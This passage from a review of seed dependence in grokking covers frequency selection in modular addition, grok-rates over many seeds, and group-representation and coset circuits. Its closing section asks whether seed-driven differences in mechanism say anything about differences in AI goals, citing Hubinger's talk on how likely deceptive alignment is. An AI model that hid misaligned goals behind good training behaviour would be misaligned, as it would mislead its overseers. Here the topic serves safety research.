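The combination of frequencies also seems to matter. Ding and colleagues took the initial values of embeddings from an earlier training run, removed all but one or two frequencies, and trained again. With only the frequency that had ended up strongest in the earlier run, the network restored others and finished with four. With the two strongest, it learned the task using just those two and reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷. With two chosen at random, it had difficulty and finished with at least three. Since no single frequency is better in itself, the difference must come from how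 well the two work together or from how well they fit the rest of the initial weights and the training pairs. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

More frequencies survived when the embeddings had more entries or the modulus was larger, and fewer survived with stronger weight decay. Without any weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network memorized the training data instead of generalizing. In the wide one-hot networks, by contrast, keeping every frequency goes with a clean solution.

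### Predicting the outcome before training

A wide one-hot network will learn all the frequencies, whatever the seed. One can try to predict which frequency each neuron will learn by using its initial magnitudes and misalignments. This should work well when the weights are very small and the neurons square their inputs, but it is unclear how accurate the predictions are in ordinary networks.

In networks with trained embeddings, the initial weights indicate how likely each frequency is to survive. Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell surviving frequencies from the others, using the initial signal and how fast the signal was changing at step 4, and it was right 83.8% of the time. With three to five survivors out of 29 frequencies, always predicting that a frequency will die out would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier may be no better than this unless the test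 used equal numbers of surviving and disappearing frequencies, which the paper doesn't mention. Because the classifier also uses information from the first steps of training, its predictions aren't based on the initial weights alone.

Predicting the complete set of frequencies a network learns is harder than rating frequencies one at a time, because frequencies influence each other. Ding and colleagues modeled this with linear equations in which the growth of each signal depends on the current size of all the signals. Some pairs of frequencies appeared to help each other, and others appeared to compete. The equations reproduced the first 1,000 steps of training well, even when most of the coefficients were zero. But the researchers estimated the coefficients from the same training runs, so the equations describe past runs and can't yet forecast new ones.

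## Counting over many seeds: runs that never generalize

Researchers have compared frequencies and procedures almost entirely in networks that had learned to add. Other runs, some differing only in their seed, fit their training pairs but still get most held-out pairs wrong when training stops. A single failure is weak evidence about the settings, because the next seed may succeed. Ootani's grok-rate, the share of seeds that succeed, is a better measure.

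### A rate needs a threshold and a budget

A grok-rate depends on the accuracy on held-out pairs that counts as success and on how long the network is allowed to train. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, set early criteria for both. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, applied a stricter threshold to 960 runs. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) covers six operations modulo 97, with three seeds each.

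| Study | Held-out accuracy required | Training budget |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | above 90% | 100,000 steps |
| *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* | 90% | 200,000 steps |
| Hampton and colleagues | above 95% | 50,000 epochs |
| Ootani | 70% | 1,200 to 1,500 epochs |

A run that fails within its epoch limit may just need more time. Hampton and colleagues trained a plain one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for p = 113, and 8 of 25 runs passed 95% within 50,000 epochs. Those eight took 37,350 epochs on average, so some of the other 17 would probably have succeeded later. Judging by the spread of their times, stopping at 25,000 epochs would have missed at least six of the eight. Hampton and colleagues therefore treat unfinished runs as censored, as medical statisticians do with patients still alive when a trial ends.

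Training time also rises steeply as the data shrink. Power and colleagues measured a 40 to 50% increase for each 1% of the table removed from the training data. If that rate held over five percentage points, training would take five to eight times as long. With a fixed training budget, runs that need more time are counted as failures, so the success rate appears to fall.

Ootani sets the budget in epochs and trains in batches of 16, so a network with more training examples also gets more updates. A run at 40% coverage gets four times as many updates as one at 10%. Part of the apparent effect of coverage could therefore come from longer training.

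The number of runs counted as never generalizing also depends on the accuracy threshold. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, two of the six operations never generalized, but accuracy on them reached up to 78%, which might count as success under Ootani's 70% rule. Some researchers also change the threshold within a study. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) uses a lower threshold of 95% for one set of experiments because accuracy fluctuated more when there was less data.

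A threshold of 70% is especially lenient on a small table. Ootani often trains on 80 of the 100 pairs for addition modulo 10, which leaves 20 held-out pairs, so 14 right answers are enough. A network that memorized its training pairs and learned only that order doesn't matter could answer 3 + 4 whenever 4 + 3 was in the training set. Without learning to add, it would get about 73% of the held-out pairs right on average, assuming the split treats the two orders as separate pairs. Raising the threshold to 80% lowers Ootani's highest rate for this task from 90% to 70%.

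Runs that generalize can also relapse. Hampton and colleagues count a run as successful when its test accuracy first passes 95%, and all 25 of their plain two-layer transformers succeeded. Test accuracy later fell to 95% or below at least once in 22 of them, though 23 of the 25 ended above 95%. In 19 of the 22, accuracy on the training pairs also dropped, so these relapses were probably general disruptions of training rather than a return to memorization. The team decided to analyze relapses only after seeing the results.

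Rates estimated from a few seeds are very imprecise. By the usual 95% interval, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, and four successes in ten runs are compatible with any rate from 17% to 69%. Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points between groups of ten seeds as noise.

### How coverage and weight decay change the rate

The pretrained model from which Ootani starts every run had seen only 500,000 tokens of web text. The tasks are written out as text, and every answer is a single digit. The grok-rate rises steeply with coverage:

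| Task | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab + cd) mod 7 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| (ab + cd) mod 9 | – | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| (ab + cd) mod 10 | – | 0/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 | – | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |

Larger groups of ten seeds replace two of these pilot results. At 20% coverage, three of ten runs succeeded on (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 and four of ten on (ab + cd) mod 10, so the apparent difference between 3/5 and 0/3 was mostly noise. At 30% coverage, nine of ten runs succeeded on (a + b)(c + d) mod 10.

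Ootani concludes that the required coverage depends more on the modulus, which sets the number of possible answers, than on the formula. At 20% coverage, all ten runs succeeded on both formulas when the modulus was 8. Results on a smaller task, (ab + c) mod M, are consistent with this conclusion. At 60% coverage, every run succeeded for moduli up to 8, half did for 9, and 30% did for 10.

But at 30% coverage, none of the ten runs succeeded for modulus 5, while all ten did for modulus 6. Ootani attributes this to the fact that 5 divides 10, the number of digits, which gives the inputs extra structure. Modulus 10 also divides 10, so its larger number of answers may not be the only reason for its low success rates.

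Another experiment kept the total number of training examples at 160, or 1.6% of all inputs to (ab + cd) mod 10. A single network failed to learn the function in any of ten seeds. Ootani then trained one network on 80 multiplication examples and another on 80 addition examples, and fed the products from the first into the second. Each network's examples covered 80% of its table, and with weight decay of 0.1 all ten pairs passed the threshold. A single network trained to write out the intermediate results for the original 160 examples still failed in all ten seeds. This suggests that the pairs succeeded because of their higher coverage, not because they trained on intermediate answers.

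However, some of these successes relied on memorization. In one seed, the combined system was right 97% of the time when the final addition had been in the training set and 10% of the time when it hadn't. Because most additions had been in the training set, such a system can score above 70% without having learned to add.

Weight decay had an equally large effect. On addition modulo 10 with 80% coverage, the grok-rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. (Ootani reports ten seeds for each value, but ten seeds cannot give 27%, so that figure must come from a larger group.) At 1.0 the average best accuracy was only 2%, so the network apparently learned nothing useful. Nanda and colleagues used a different setup, in which weight decay of 1.0 worked in all five main runs.

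These results come from one small model and a single author. The author used AI tools to run the experiments, analyze the results and draft the paper, and reports having verified all of it. The code and the records for each seed are public. No modulus was larger than 10, and training started from a pretrained model, which removes one of the usual sources of randomness. The delay before generalization was short, with training accuracy only slightly ahead of held-out accuracy, so the grok-rate here mostly measures whether a network generalizes at all. The embeddings did not form the circles that researchers have found in larger networks, so these networks may be adding in a different way.

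### Settings where every seed succeeds

In many setups, failure is rare or absent. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with one layer of 512 neurons on 70% of the table for p = 113. Every seed reached 100% accuracy within 1,000 epochs at each of several initial weight sizes, and the final losses were within 5% of each other. The paper gives the number of seeds per setting as ten in the main text but five in the appendix. On a second task, classifying simulated magnets as ordered or disordered, one of ten seeds kept failing when the initial weights were large.

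The success rate can vary widely between similar setups. Hampton and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network with the same prime, coverage, width and weight decay as Nanda and colleagues. All five of Nanda and colleagues' runs generalized by about 14,000 epochs, but only two of the ten in Hampton and colleagues' standard group had generalized by 50,000. Hampton and colleagues used a 40% lower learning rate, which should slow training, but probably not by this much, and they don't explain the difference.

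When Hampton and colleagues changed only the scale of the logits, multiplying them by ten, all ten of these seeds passed 95%, after 21,900 epochs on average. All ten also succeeded, after 4,500 epochs, when the researchers instead rescaled the network's internal vectors to length 1 after every layer. In a separate group of 25 runs, adding a second layer raised the number of successes from 8 to 25. So the initial weights of seeds that fail under the standard settings don't make learning impossible.

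This study also has limits. Most comparisons use one prime and one split, the authors used AI tools for code and drafting, and their repository is private.

### Why runs stall

The main explanations date from 2022 to 2025, before these larger counts. They address different obstacles, and more than one may apply to the same run.

Liu and colleagues proposed that the training pairs must determine how the embeddings are arranged. They studied ordinary addition, without remainders, in a network that adds the two numbers' embeddings and decodes the result. Since 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 have the same answer, training on both pushes the two sums of embeddings to the same point. Each such match gives an equation the embeddings must satisfy. With enough equations, only evenly spaced embeddings satisfy them all, and the network can then answer pairs it has never seen.

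Two training sets of the same size can differ in whether they force equal spacing. With the numbers 0 to 3, the pairs 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 give two equations, which together force equal spacing. The pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 give only one equation, so the gap between 1 and 2 can be any size.

For ten numbers, the theory predicts that the chance of a random training set fixing the arrangement rises sharply at about 40% coverage. Trained networks showed a transition at about the same point. Just above it, training takes longer because the even spacing forms slowly. The 40% figure is specific to this simplified task, but transformers can learn modular addition from 30% of the table.

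Liu and colleagues also divided failures into memorization, where the network fits its training pairs but doesn't generalize, and confusion, where it doesn't fit even the training pairs. Failures with too little data are usually memorization. Ootani's failed runs at a weight decay of 1.0 look more like confusion.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network that has already memorized its training pairs would change. They call a solution efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. With each added training pair, memorization needs larger weights to produce the same logits, while the general rule covers new pairs without larger weights. Above some critical number of training pairs, the general rule is therefore more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. Nanda and colleagues had similarly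 speculated that grokking occurs when there is just enough data to make generalization slightly preferable.

Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on random answers, which they could only memorize. With more training pairs, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, whereas networks that had learned the general rule did not.

They also took networks that had learned the complete table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and this threshold didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. This is strong evidence that below the critical size, training with weight decay leads to memorization even when the network starts with the general rule. Runs that far below the critical size would never generalize, however long they trained.

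Near the critical training-set size, the result of a run depends on its seed. Varma and colleagues trained ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12 to 16% of the table for p = 113. At least six of these 200 runs ended at intermediate accuracy, one at 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels in turn, before generalizing fully. They guess that many of the unfinished runs would have improved with more training.

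The seed changes how efficient a run's solutions are, which shifts that run's critical size. Varma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that networks with different frequencies may differ in efficiency. If they are right, the chance events that determine a network's frequencies also affect whether it generalizes.

Their theory predicts that stronger weight decay speeds up generalization but doesn't change the critical size. The rise in Ootani's rate from 20% to 90% may therefore reflect faster learning within a fixed training budget. They acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because networks sometimes generalize without weight decay.

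In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues explain why so many kinds of network memorize first. Early in training, the weights often change so little that a network behaves like a kernel method, answering a new pair based on its similarity to the training pairs. The measure of similarity depends on the initial weights. Because these are chosen in the same random way for every number, 3 + 4 is on average no more similar to 2 + 5, which has the same answer, than to 2 + 6, which doesn't. They prove that such a method must train on at least a constant fraction of all pairs to generalize, however large p is.

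Once the weights have changed substantially, the network can learn a better measure of similarity. For networks with squaring neurons and suitably limited weights, training on a fraction of the table that shrinks roughly as p^(−1/3) is then enough to guarantee generalization. In the experiments, the measure of similarity changed very little until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed a great deal. Smaller initial weights removed the delay. The proof covers all seeds alike, so it explains why runs begin by memorizing but not why only some go on to generalize.

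Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can keep a network from generalizing. A network that has fitted its training pairs can reduce its loss further just by making its logits larger. Once the right answer's logit exceeds the others by around 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1 and the loss to zero, and that training pair largely stops contributing to learning. They call this softmax collapse, after the softmax formula that turns logits into probabilities. When they used more precise arithmetic or replaced softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks generalized without any regularization.

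Hampton and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. They tested eight settings without weight decay, with ten seeds each. In six, the logits could grow without limit, and none of the 60 runs succeeded. In the other two, the network's internal vectors and output weights had fixed lengths, which capped the logits, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Softmax collapse would explain why weight decay was essential in some of their settings and unnecessary in others, but they didn't check for it, so the cause could be different.

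### What the seed decides

Softmax collapse consistently prevents generalization. Ootani also produced rounding differences by changing the number of processor threads, which changed which runs succeeded but had no clear effect on how many did. Ootani trained 300 seeds on addition modulo 10 with one thread and again with four. With four threads, 28 seeds that had failed with one thread succeeded, and 21 that had succeeded failed. The total rose only from 74 to 81, a difference that chance could easily produce.

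A comparison between a CPU and a GPU gave a similar result. Of 100 seeds, 86 succeeded on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 had different outcomes on the two. These counts depend on the accuracy threshold. For thresholds between 60% and 80%, the number of seeds with different outcomes ranged from 45 to 62 of 300 in the thread comparison and from 8 to 23 of 100 in the CPU-GPU comparison.

The seed itself had a considerable influence on the outcome in the comparison of one and four threads. If it had none and every run succeeded independently at these rates, about 115 of the 300 seeds would have changed outcome, but only 49 did. In the comparison of processors, 19 seeds changed outcome, not many fewer than the roughly 25 expected by chance. Of the 14 seeds that failed on the ordinary processor, five also failed on the graphics processor, compared with about two expected by chance. Seeds that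 reliably fail are therefore hard to identify at this higher success rate.

In Ootani's earlier small samples, changing the number of threads seemed to reduce the success rate from 95% to 55%, and using a graphics processor seemed to reduce it to 45%. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared the same seeds with and without each change.

Ootani describes a third mistake in the same terms, but it had a different cause. The model had seemed incapable of learning (ab + cd) mod 10 because all ten seeds failed at about 8% coverage. More seeds at that coverage might well have failed too. A change of settings overturned the conclusion, and Ootani credits higher coverage in one part of the paper and stronger weight decay in another. Running many seeds helps researchers avoid mistaking luck for an effect, but it doesn't show what would happen under other settings.

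Hampton and colleagues combined each of five selections of training pairs with each of five sets of initial weights. If unfinished runs count as 50,000 epochs, the plain one-layer network took about 38,000 epochs on average with one selection and nearly 50,000 with another. Some selections may therefore be easier to learn from than others, though five runs per selection are too few to be sure.

The amount of data, the regularization and the network design determine how likely a run is to generalize. Nearly every seed has the same outcome well inside the region where generalization is easy, or far below the critical amount of data. Near the boundary, the seed helps determine whether a run generalizes, and sometimes rounding is enough to change the result.

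## Other small tasks, and seeds that disagree on new inputs

As in modular addition, networks that have fully learned a harder table, such as one for combining permutations or multiplying modulo a composite number, give the same answers even when the seed has changed how they compute them. But when a task allows inputs of any length, training can't cover them all, so two networks that do equally well on ordinary tests may still disagree on longer or unfamiliar inputs.

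### Permutations and representations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects. There are 120 permutations of five objects, and applying two in a row always has the same effect as applying a single one. The network receives two permutations and must output the one equivalent to applying both, so the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 cells. Unlike in addition, order matters. If three books stand in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

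The permutations of five objects form a group called S5. In a group, one can combine any two elements and undo any element. The numbers 0 to n − 1 also form a group under addition modulo n.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, each frequency k gives a different representation, which assigns to the number a the matrix that rotates a circle by 2πka/p. Choosing a frequency is therefore a special case of choosing a representation.

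S5 has seven irreducible representations, which are ones that don't split into smaller parts. One assigns 1 to every permutation, so it doesn't help with the task. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and comes from the positions of the five objects. Multiplying it by the sign gives standard-sign, which also uses 4 × 4 matrices. Two more representations use 5 × 5 matrices, and the last uses 6 × 6.

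### One family of procedures

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a procedure that works for any finite group. The network looks up the matrices of a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix of each candidate answer c. The candidate's logit is the trace of the final matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). For the right answer, the final matrix is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock logit.

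For the standard representation of S5, the trace is the number of objects that the candidate puts in the right place, minus one. The table gives the scores of all 120 candidates, sorted by how they differ from the right answer:

| Difference from the right answer | Candidates | Standard | Standard-sign | Standard plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | **4** | **4** | **5** |
| Two objects swapped | 10 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
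| Three objects rotated | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four objects rotated | 30 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Three rotated, the other two swapped | 20 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| All five rotated | 24 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With the standard representation alone, the right answer scores 2 higher than the next-highest candidates. Adding the sign representation lowers the score of every candidate an odd number of swaps from the right answer, including those next-highest ones, and the lead grows to 3.

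Chughtai and colleagues' main network used this combination. It had one layer of 128 neurons and no attention, and was trained on 40% of the table. The sign and standard scores together explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits, and keeping only those scores reduced the loss by 70%. Seven neurons handled the sign, 119 handled the standard representation, and two were never active.

Ablation showed that the standard matrix of the product matters much more than the sign. Deleting the matrix from the neurons' output raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing among 120 answers. Deleting the sign raised it only to 0.0009. The sign alone can't identify the answer, since half of all permutations share it, but it increases the network's confidence.

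### Which representations a seed leads to

Chughtai and colleagues used these networks to test two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality means only that they share the same principles, which each network implements in its own somewhat arbitrary way.

They trained a transformer and a network without attention on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. By their measures, every network followed the general procedure. In each network, a few representations accounted for more than 93% of the embeddings and of the final matrix.

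For S5, the team also trained 50 seeds of the network without attention. Most runs ended with two representations, typically sign and standard, but some had more. Standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations each appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The team states that the training data and architecture were the same across seeds. Training used all the examples at every step, so the differences must come from the initial weights. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

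The seed still affects which representations of S5 a network learns, but some are more likely than others. In addition modulo a prime, by contrast, every frequency is equally likely. No relabelling of the 120 permutations turns one representation of S5 into another, so the representations need not be equally common.

The team had expected networks to prefer simpler representations, but the odds only roughly follow that rule. The five-dimensional representations were about as common as standard-sign, which has four dimensions. Standard-sign was also less common than standard, although it performs better for weights of the same total size, leading by 3 in the table above where standard leads by 2. This may be partly because networks consistently learned the sign representation first, and once it is present, standard and standard-sign both lead by 3. That would remove standard's disadvantage,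 but it doesn't explain why networks prefer it.

The seed can also affect how training proceeds. In one run, the test loss fell, levelled off while the network learned a five-dimensional representation at around epoch 100,000, and then fell again. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the networks without attention, even though they had more parameters.

### Cosets instead of matrices

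Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects, and analyzed networks that had generalized fully. They found that the networks sort permutations into cosets. They did not find the networks multiplying matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

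A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two gives a permutation in the set. One example is the 24 permutations of five objects that leave the first object in place. The cosets of this subgroup divide all 120 permutations into five sets of 24, according to where the first object goes. S5, the group of all 120 permutations, has 156 subgroups, so there are many ways to sort the permutations into cosets.

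A neuron can use such a sorting to check one fact about the answer. Suppose it checks whether the two permutations together move an object from place 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves the object to some intermediate place, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second permutation moves an object from some place to place 5, and the neuron receives the negative of that place's number. If the two places match, the numbers cancel. For example, if both are place 2, the neuron receives 2 − 2 = 0.

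If the second permutation instead takes the object in place 4 to place 5, the neuron receives 2 + 2 = 4 and becomes active. An active neuron therefore means the answer does not move the object from place 1 to place 5, and the final matrix can lower the logits of all candidates that do. A negative total also means the places don't match, but the neuron outputs zero, as it does for a match, so the network needs another neuron with reversed signs to detect those cases. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, the network can identify any of the 120 permutations.

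Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varied within the cosets of every subgroup. More than 99.2% of neurons met their basic criterion for following a coset pattern. When the team deleted the rest, 126 of the 128 S5 networks kept the same accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

They also changed the networks in ways for which the coset account makes clear predictions:

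| Change | Mean accuracy over 128 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Make neurons output absolute values | 100% |

With the last change, each neuron outputs absolute values, so it is active whenever the two places don't match and no longer needs a partner. The coset account therefore predicts an improvement, and the loss did fall. (The paper's table shows a drop from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, while the text says the loss roughly halved.) Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

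These experiments are less suited to isolating the effect of the initial weights, because each run also drew a new training set. Still, networks clearly differed in when they formed their coset circuits and, for one type of ten-element subgroup, in which of two five-dimensional representations the circuits used. Classifying networks by representation would separate these into two circuits, but Stander and colleagues count them as one because they behave identically.

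### Why both accounts fit, and a test by proof

Much of the evidence from 2023 is consistent with both accounts. Under the standard representation, a candidate's score is the number of objects it puts in the right place, minus one. A network that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices and a network that counts correctly placed objects can therefore produce the same logits, up to a constant. The weights don't distinguish the two accounts either, because any list of numbers that depends only on where one object goes is a combination of the standard representation and a constant. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

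Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure in the weights that accounts for both sets of observations. For the standard representation of S5, the structure is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which every matrix of the representation permutes. For the even permutations of five objects, the corresponding vectors in one trained network formed the corners of an icosahedron.

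Each neuron in this account has two vectors, b and b′, from the set. All neurons in a circuit share another vector, v, which can point in any direction. If ρ(x) is the matrix of permutation x, the neuron's weight is b · ρ(x)v for the first input x and −v · ρ(y)b′ for the second input y, and its output weight for candidate z is −b · ρ(z)b′.

Since ρ(x) only permutes the five vectors, b · ρ(x)v can take only five values, which are the dot products of v with each vector. That is why the neuron's input is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues saw. All the weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues saw. The numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the earlier example are one possible set of values.

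For some representations, Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer gets the highest score whatever v is. Two networks could therefore share a representation and a set of vectors, differ in v, and still give the same answers. The phases of neurons in modular addition can vary similarly.

The team also tested how completely this account describes real networks by trying to prove that the networks are accurate. A program builds an idealized network from the account and calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the others. It then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is large enough relative to this bound, the real network must get the pair right. If the account is mistaken, the resulting guarantee is weak but still true.

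For 45% of the S5 networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs. The team couldn't obtain any useful guarantee from the two earlier accounts alone. This is strong evidence that the new account is right for nearly half of the networks.

Each of the other 55% may follow the account too loosely for the proof to succeed, or it may work differently. Wu and colleagues report that many of these networks don't fit the account, so the networks as a whole may vary more than the claim that they all follow one procedure suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the coset circuits as a case of its approximate cosets, but that description is looser than the one tested here.

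### Multiplication modulo composite numbers

The procedure for groups needs an inverse for every candidate answer. Under multiplication modulo a composite number, some numbers have no inverse, because multiplying different numbers by the same factor can give the same result. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so the result and the second factor aren't enough to determine the first.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, studied how transformers learn such tables. They sorted the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. If the modulus is not divisible by the square of any prime, each class is a group under multiplication. Modulo 15, for example, 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a class with 6 as its identity, so multiplying 12 by 6 gives 72, which leaves remainder 12. The inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which leaves remainder 6.

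The team proposes that the network first identifies the product's class and then applies the group procedure within that class, using the class's own inverses. Their main network multiplied modulo 165, which has eight classes of 1 to 80 members. For the largest class, eight of the 79 possible frequencies accounted for 97.0% of the variation in the embeddings. The proposed scores explained 71.2% of the variation in the logits for that class and 99.4% for a class with only two members, where there is much less to explain.

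The evidence for the first step is weaker. One attention head followed the boundaries between classes, while the other three showed finer patterns. But a network without attention learned the task faster and performed just as well, so the task doesn't require attention. Chen and colleagues did no ablations and describe their evidence as only correlational.

They compared ten seeds for each of four moduli, counting how many principal components they needed to explain 95% of the variation in the embeddings:

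| Modulus | Factors | Mean number of components | Range over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | prime | 9.6 | 7–13 |
| 143 | 11 × 13 | 10.9 | 8–14 |
| 154 | 2 × 7 × 11 | 10.1 | 9–12 |
| 165 | 3 × 5 × 11 | 10.0 | 9–11 |

The strongest frequencies differed between seeds, but the division into classes was the same. The consistent division is less surprising than the varying frequencies, because a network has to distinguish the classes in some form to fill in the table correctly, but can use many different sets of frequencies within them. The prime modulus 113 also provides little evidence about the division, since its only classes are zero and everything else.

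The paper describes the seeds as different random initializations and doesn't say whether the training pairs also changed. It shows plots for selected seeds but doesn't report each seed's accuracy, so it isn't clear whether any of the 40 networks still made mistakes.

### Inputs that the training data leave open

Networks that have learned only part of a table's structure can disagree on the rest. Chughtai and colleagues varied the number of neurons in their S5 networks from 32 to 256 and found that the smaller ones often failed to generalize but still consistently learned the sign representation early on. The sign narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 permutations, but a network that has learned only the sign has no general way to choose among them.

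The sign also matters in a longer version of the task, in which a network must track the order of several objects through a sequence of permutations. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained on this task learn one of two mechanisms. In one, the model combines neighboring permutations, then combines the results, and so on, so eight permutations take three rounds. In the other, it first uses the sign to rule out half the possible answers, then finds the answer among those left in a similar way.

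Models with the first mechanism tend to generalize better than models with the second, so the choice of mechanism matters more than the choice between two frequencies. Li and colleagues could also steer models towards either mechanism by first training them on another task that encouraged or discouraged the use of the sign. So the seed is not the only thing that can determine the mechanism, and the steering experiments don't measure how often the seed does.

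A similar gap appears in other tasks when a model trained on short problems is tested on longer ones. A general rule would handle the longer problems, but a rule tied to the training lengths would not. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many seeds on synthetic tasks of this kind. In some settings the runs formed two clusters, one that succeeded on longer inputs and one that failed. When runs split this way, hardly any may perform near the average across seeds. Increasing model size could change the share of runs in each cluster gradually, even when a single series of runs seemed to show a sudden jump in ability.

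This is evidence of a difference in behavior that test examples of the training length could miss. Success on longer inputs doesn't show which procedure a network uses, and two networks may fail for different reasons.

In some grammar tasks, the training data fit two rules that can be stated in advance. To turn "My cat can sleep" into a question, one can move the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or move the auxiliary verb of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which follows the structure of the sentence). Both rules give "Can my cat sleep?" For "My cat that can climb has eaten", the hierarchical rule gives "Has my cat that can climb eaten?", while the linear rule moves "can" and produces an ungrammatical sentence.

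Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied when small language models follow a hierarchical rule or a linear one. Training on sentences with nested clauses favored the hierarchical rule, and training on simpler sentences favored the linear one. When the training data mixed the two, the outcome varied between seeds. Some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and the rest kept changing their behavior on unfamiliar sentences during training.

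The seed mattered most when the data didn't clearly favor one outcome, as with coverage in modular addition. But a model with the linear rule can do perfectly well on held-out sentences like those in training, unlike a network that has only memorized its sums, so the two rules can be told apart only on sentences where they conflict.

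## Whether differences in mechanism say anything about differences in goals

Two systems with different goals could behave the same in every situation their training covered, as could two language models with different grammar rules. Researchers have no reliable way to determine a network's goals from its weights, but they can often work out how a small network adds. If mechanisms and goals varied together, differences in mechanism between small networks would be useful evidence about the goals of larger systems.

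### A weak and a strong inference

Changing only the seed can change a network's mechanism, so the training data, architecture and settings don't determine everything about the trained network. The weak inference is that they may not determine its goals either.

The strong inference treats the variation in mechanisms as an estimate of the variation in goals. One can measure both by the chance that two networks trained from different seeds differ. If two seeds nearly always led to different mechanisms in one setting and rarely did in another, then by this inference goals should also vary more in the first setting.

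Finding different mechanisms across seeds refutes the claim that training always produces the same network. It is only weak evidence that goals could differ too, because the seed can change many things about a network without changing its goal. If two goals fit the same training data, that is already a reason to think training could produce either one, without any study of mechanisms.

The strong inference would be much more informative, because measuring mechanisms in small networks takes few resources. But it depends on the further premise that whatever makes mechanisms vary also makes goals vary to a similar degree.

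### Arguments from path dependence

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk transcript, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares two views of training. Under high path dependence, runs can end with very different networks, depending on the route training takes. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution.

Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes language models that did equally well on one test but very differently on another, and reinforcement-learning runs (training by reward) that succeed or fail under identical settings. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, because a network trained on arithmetic eventually computes exactly the right answers, whatever happened earlier. Frequencies vary from seed to seed in this kind of task, but his talk can still use it as an example of convergence because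 the networks reach the same answers. Hubinger notes that runs with the same training behavior may still differ in their algorithm or in how they generalize. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

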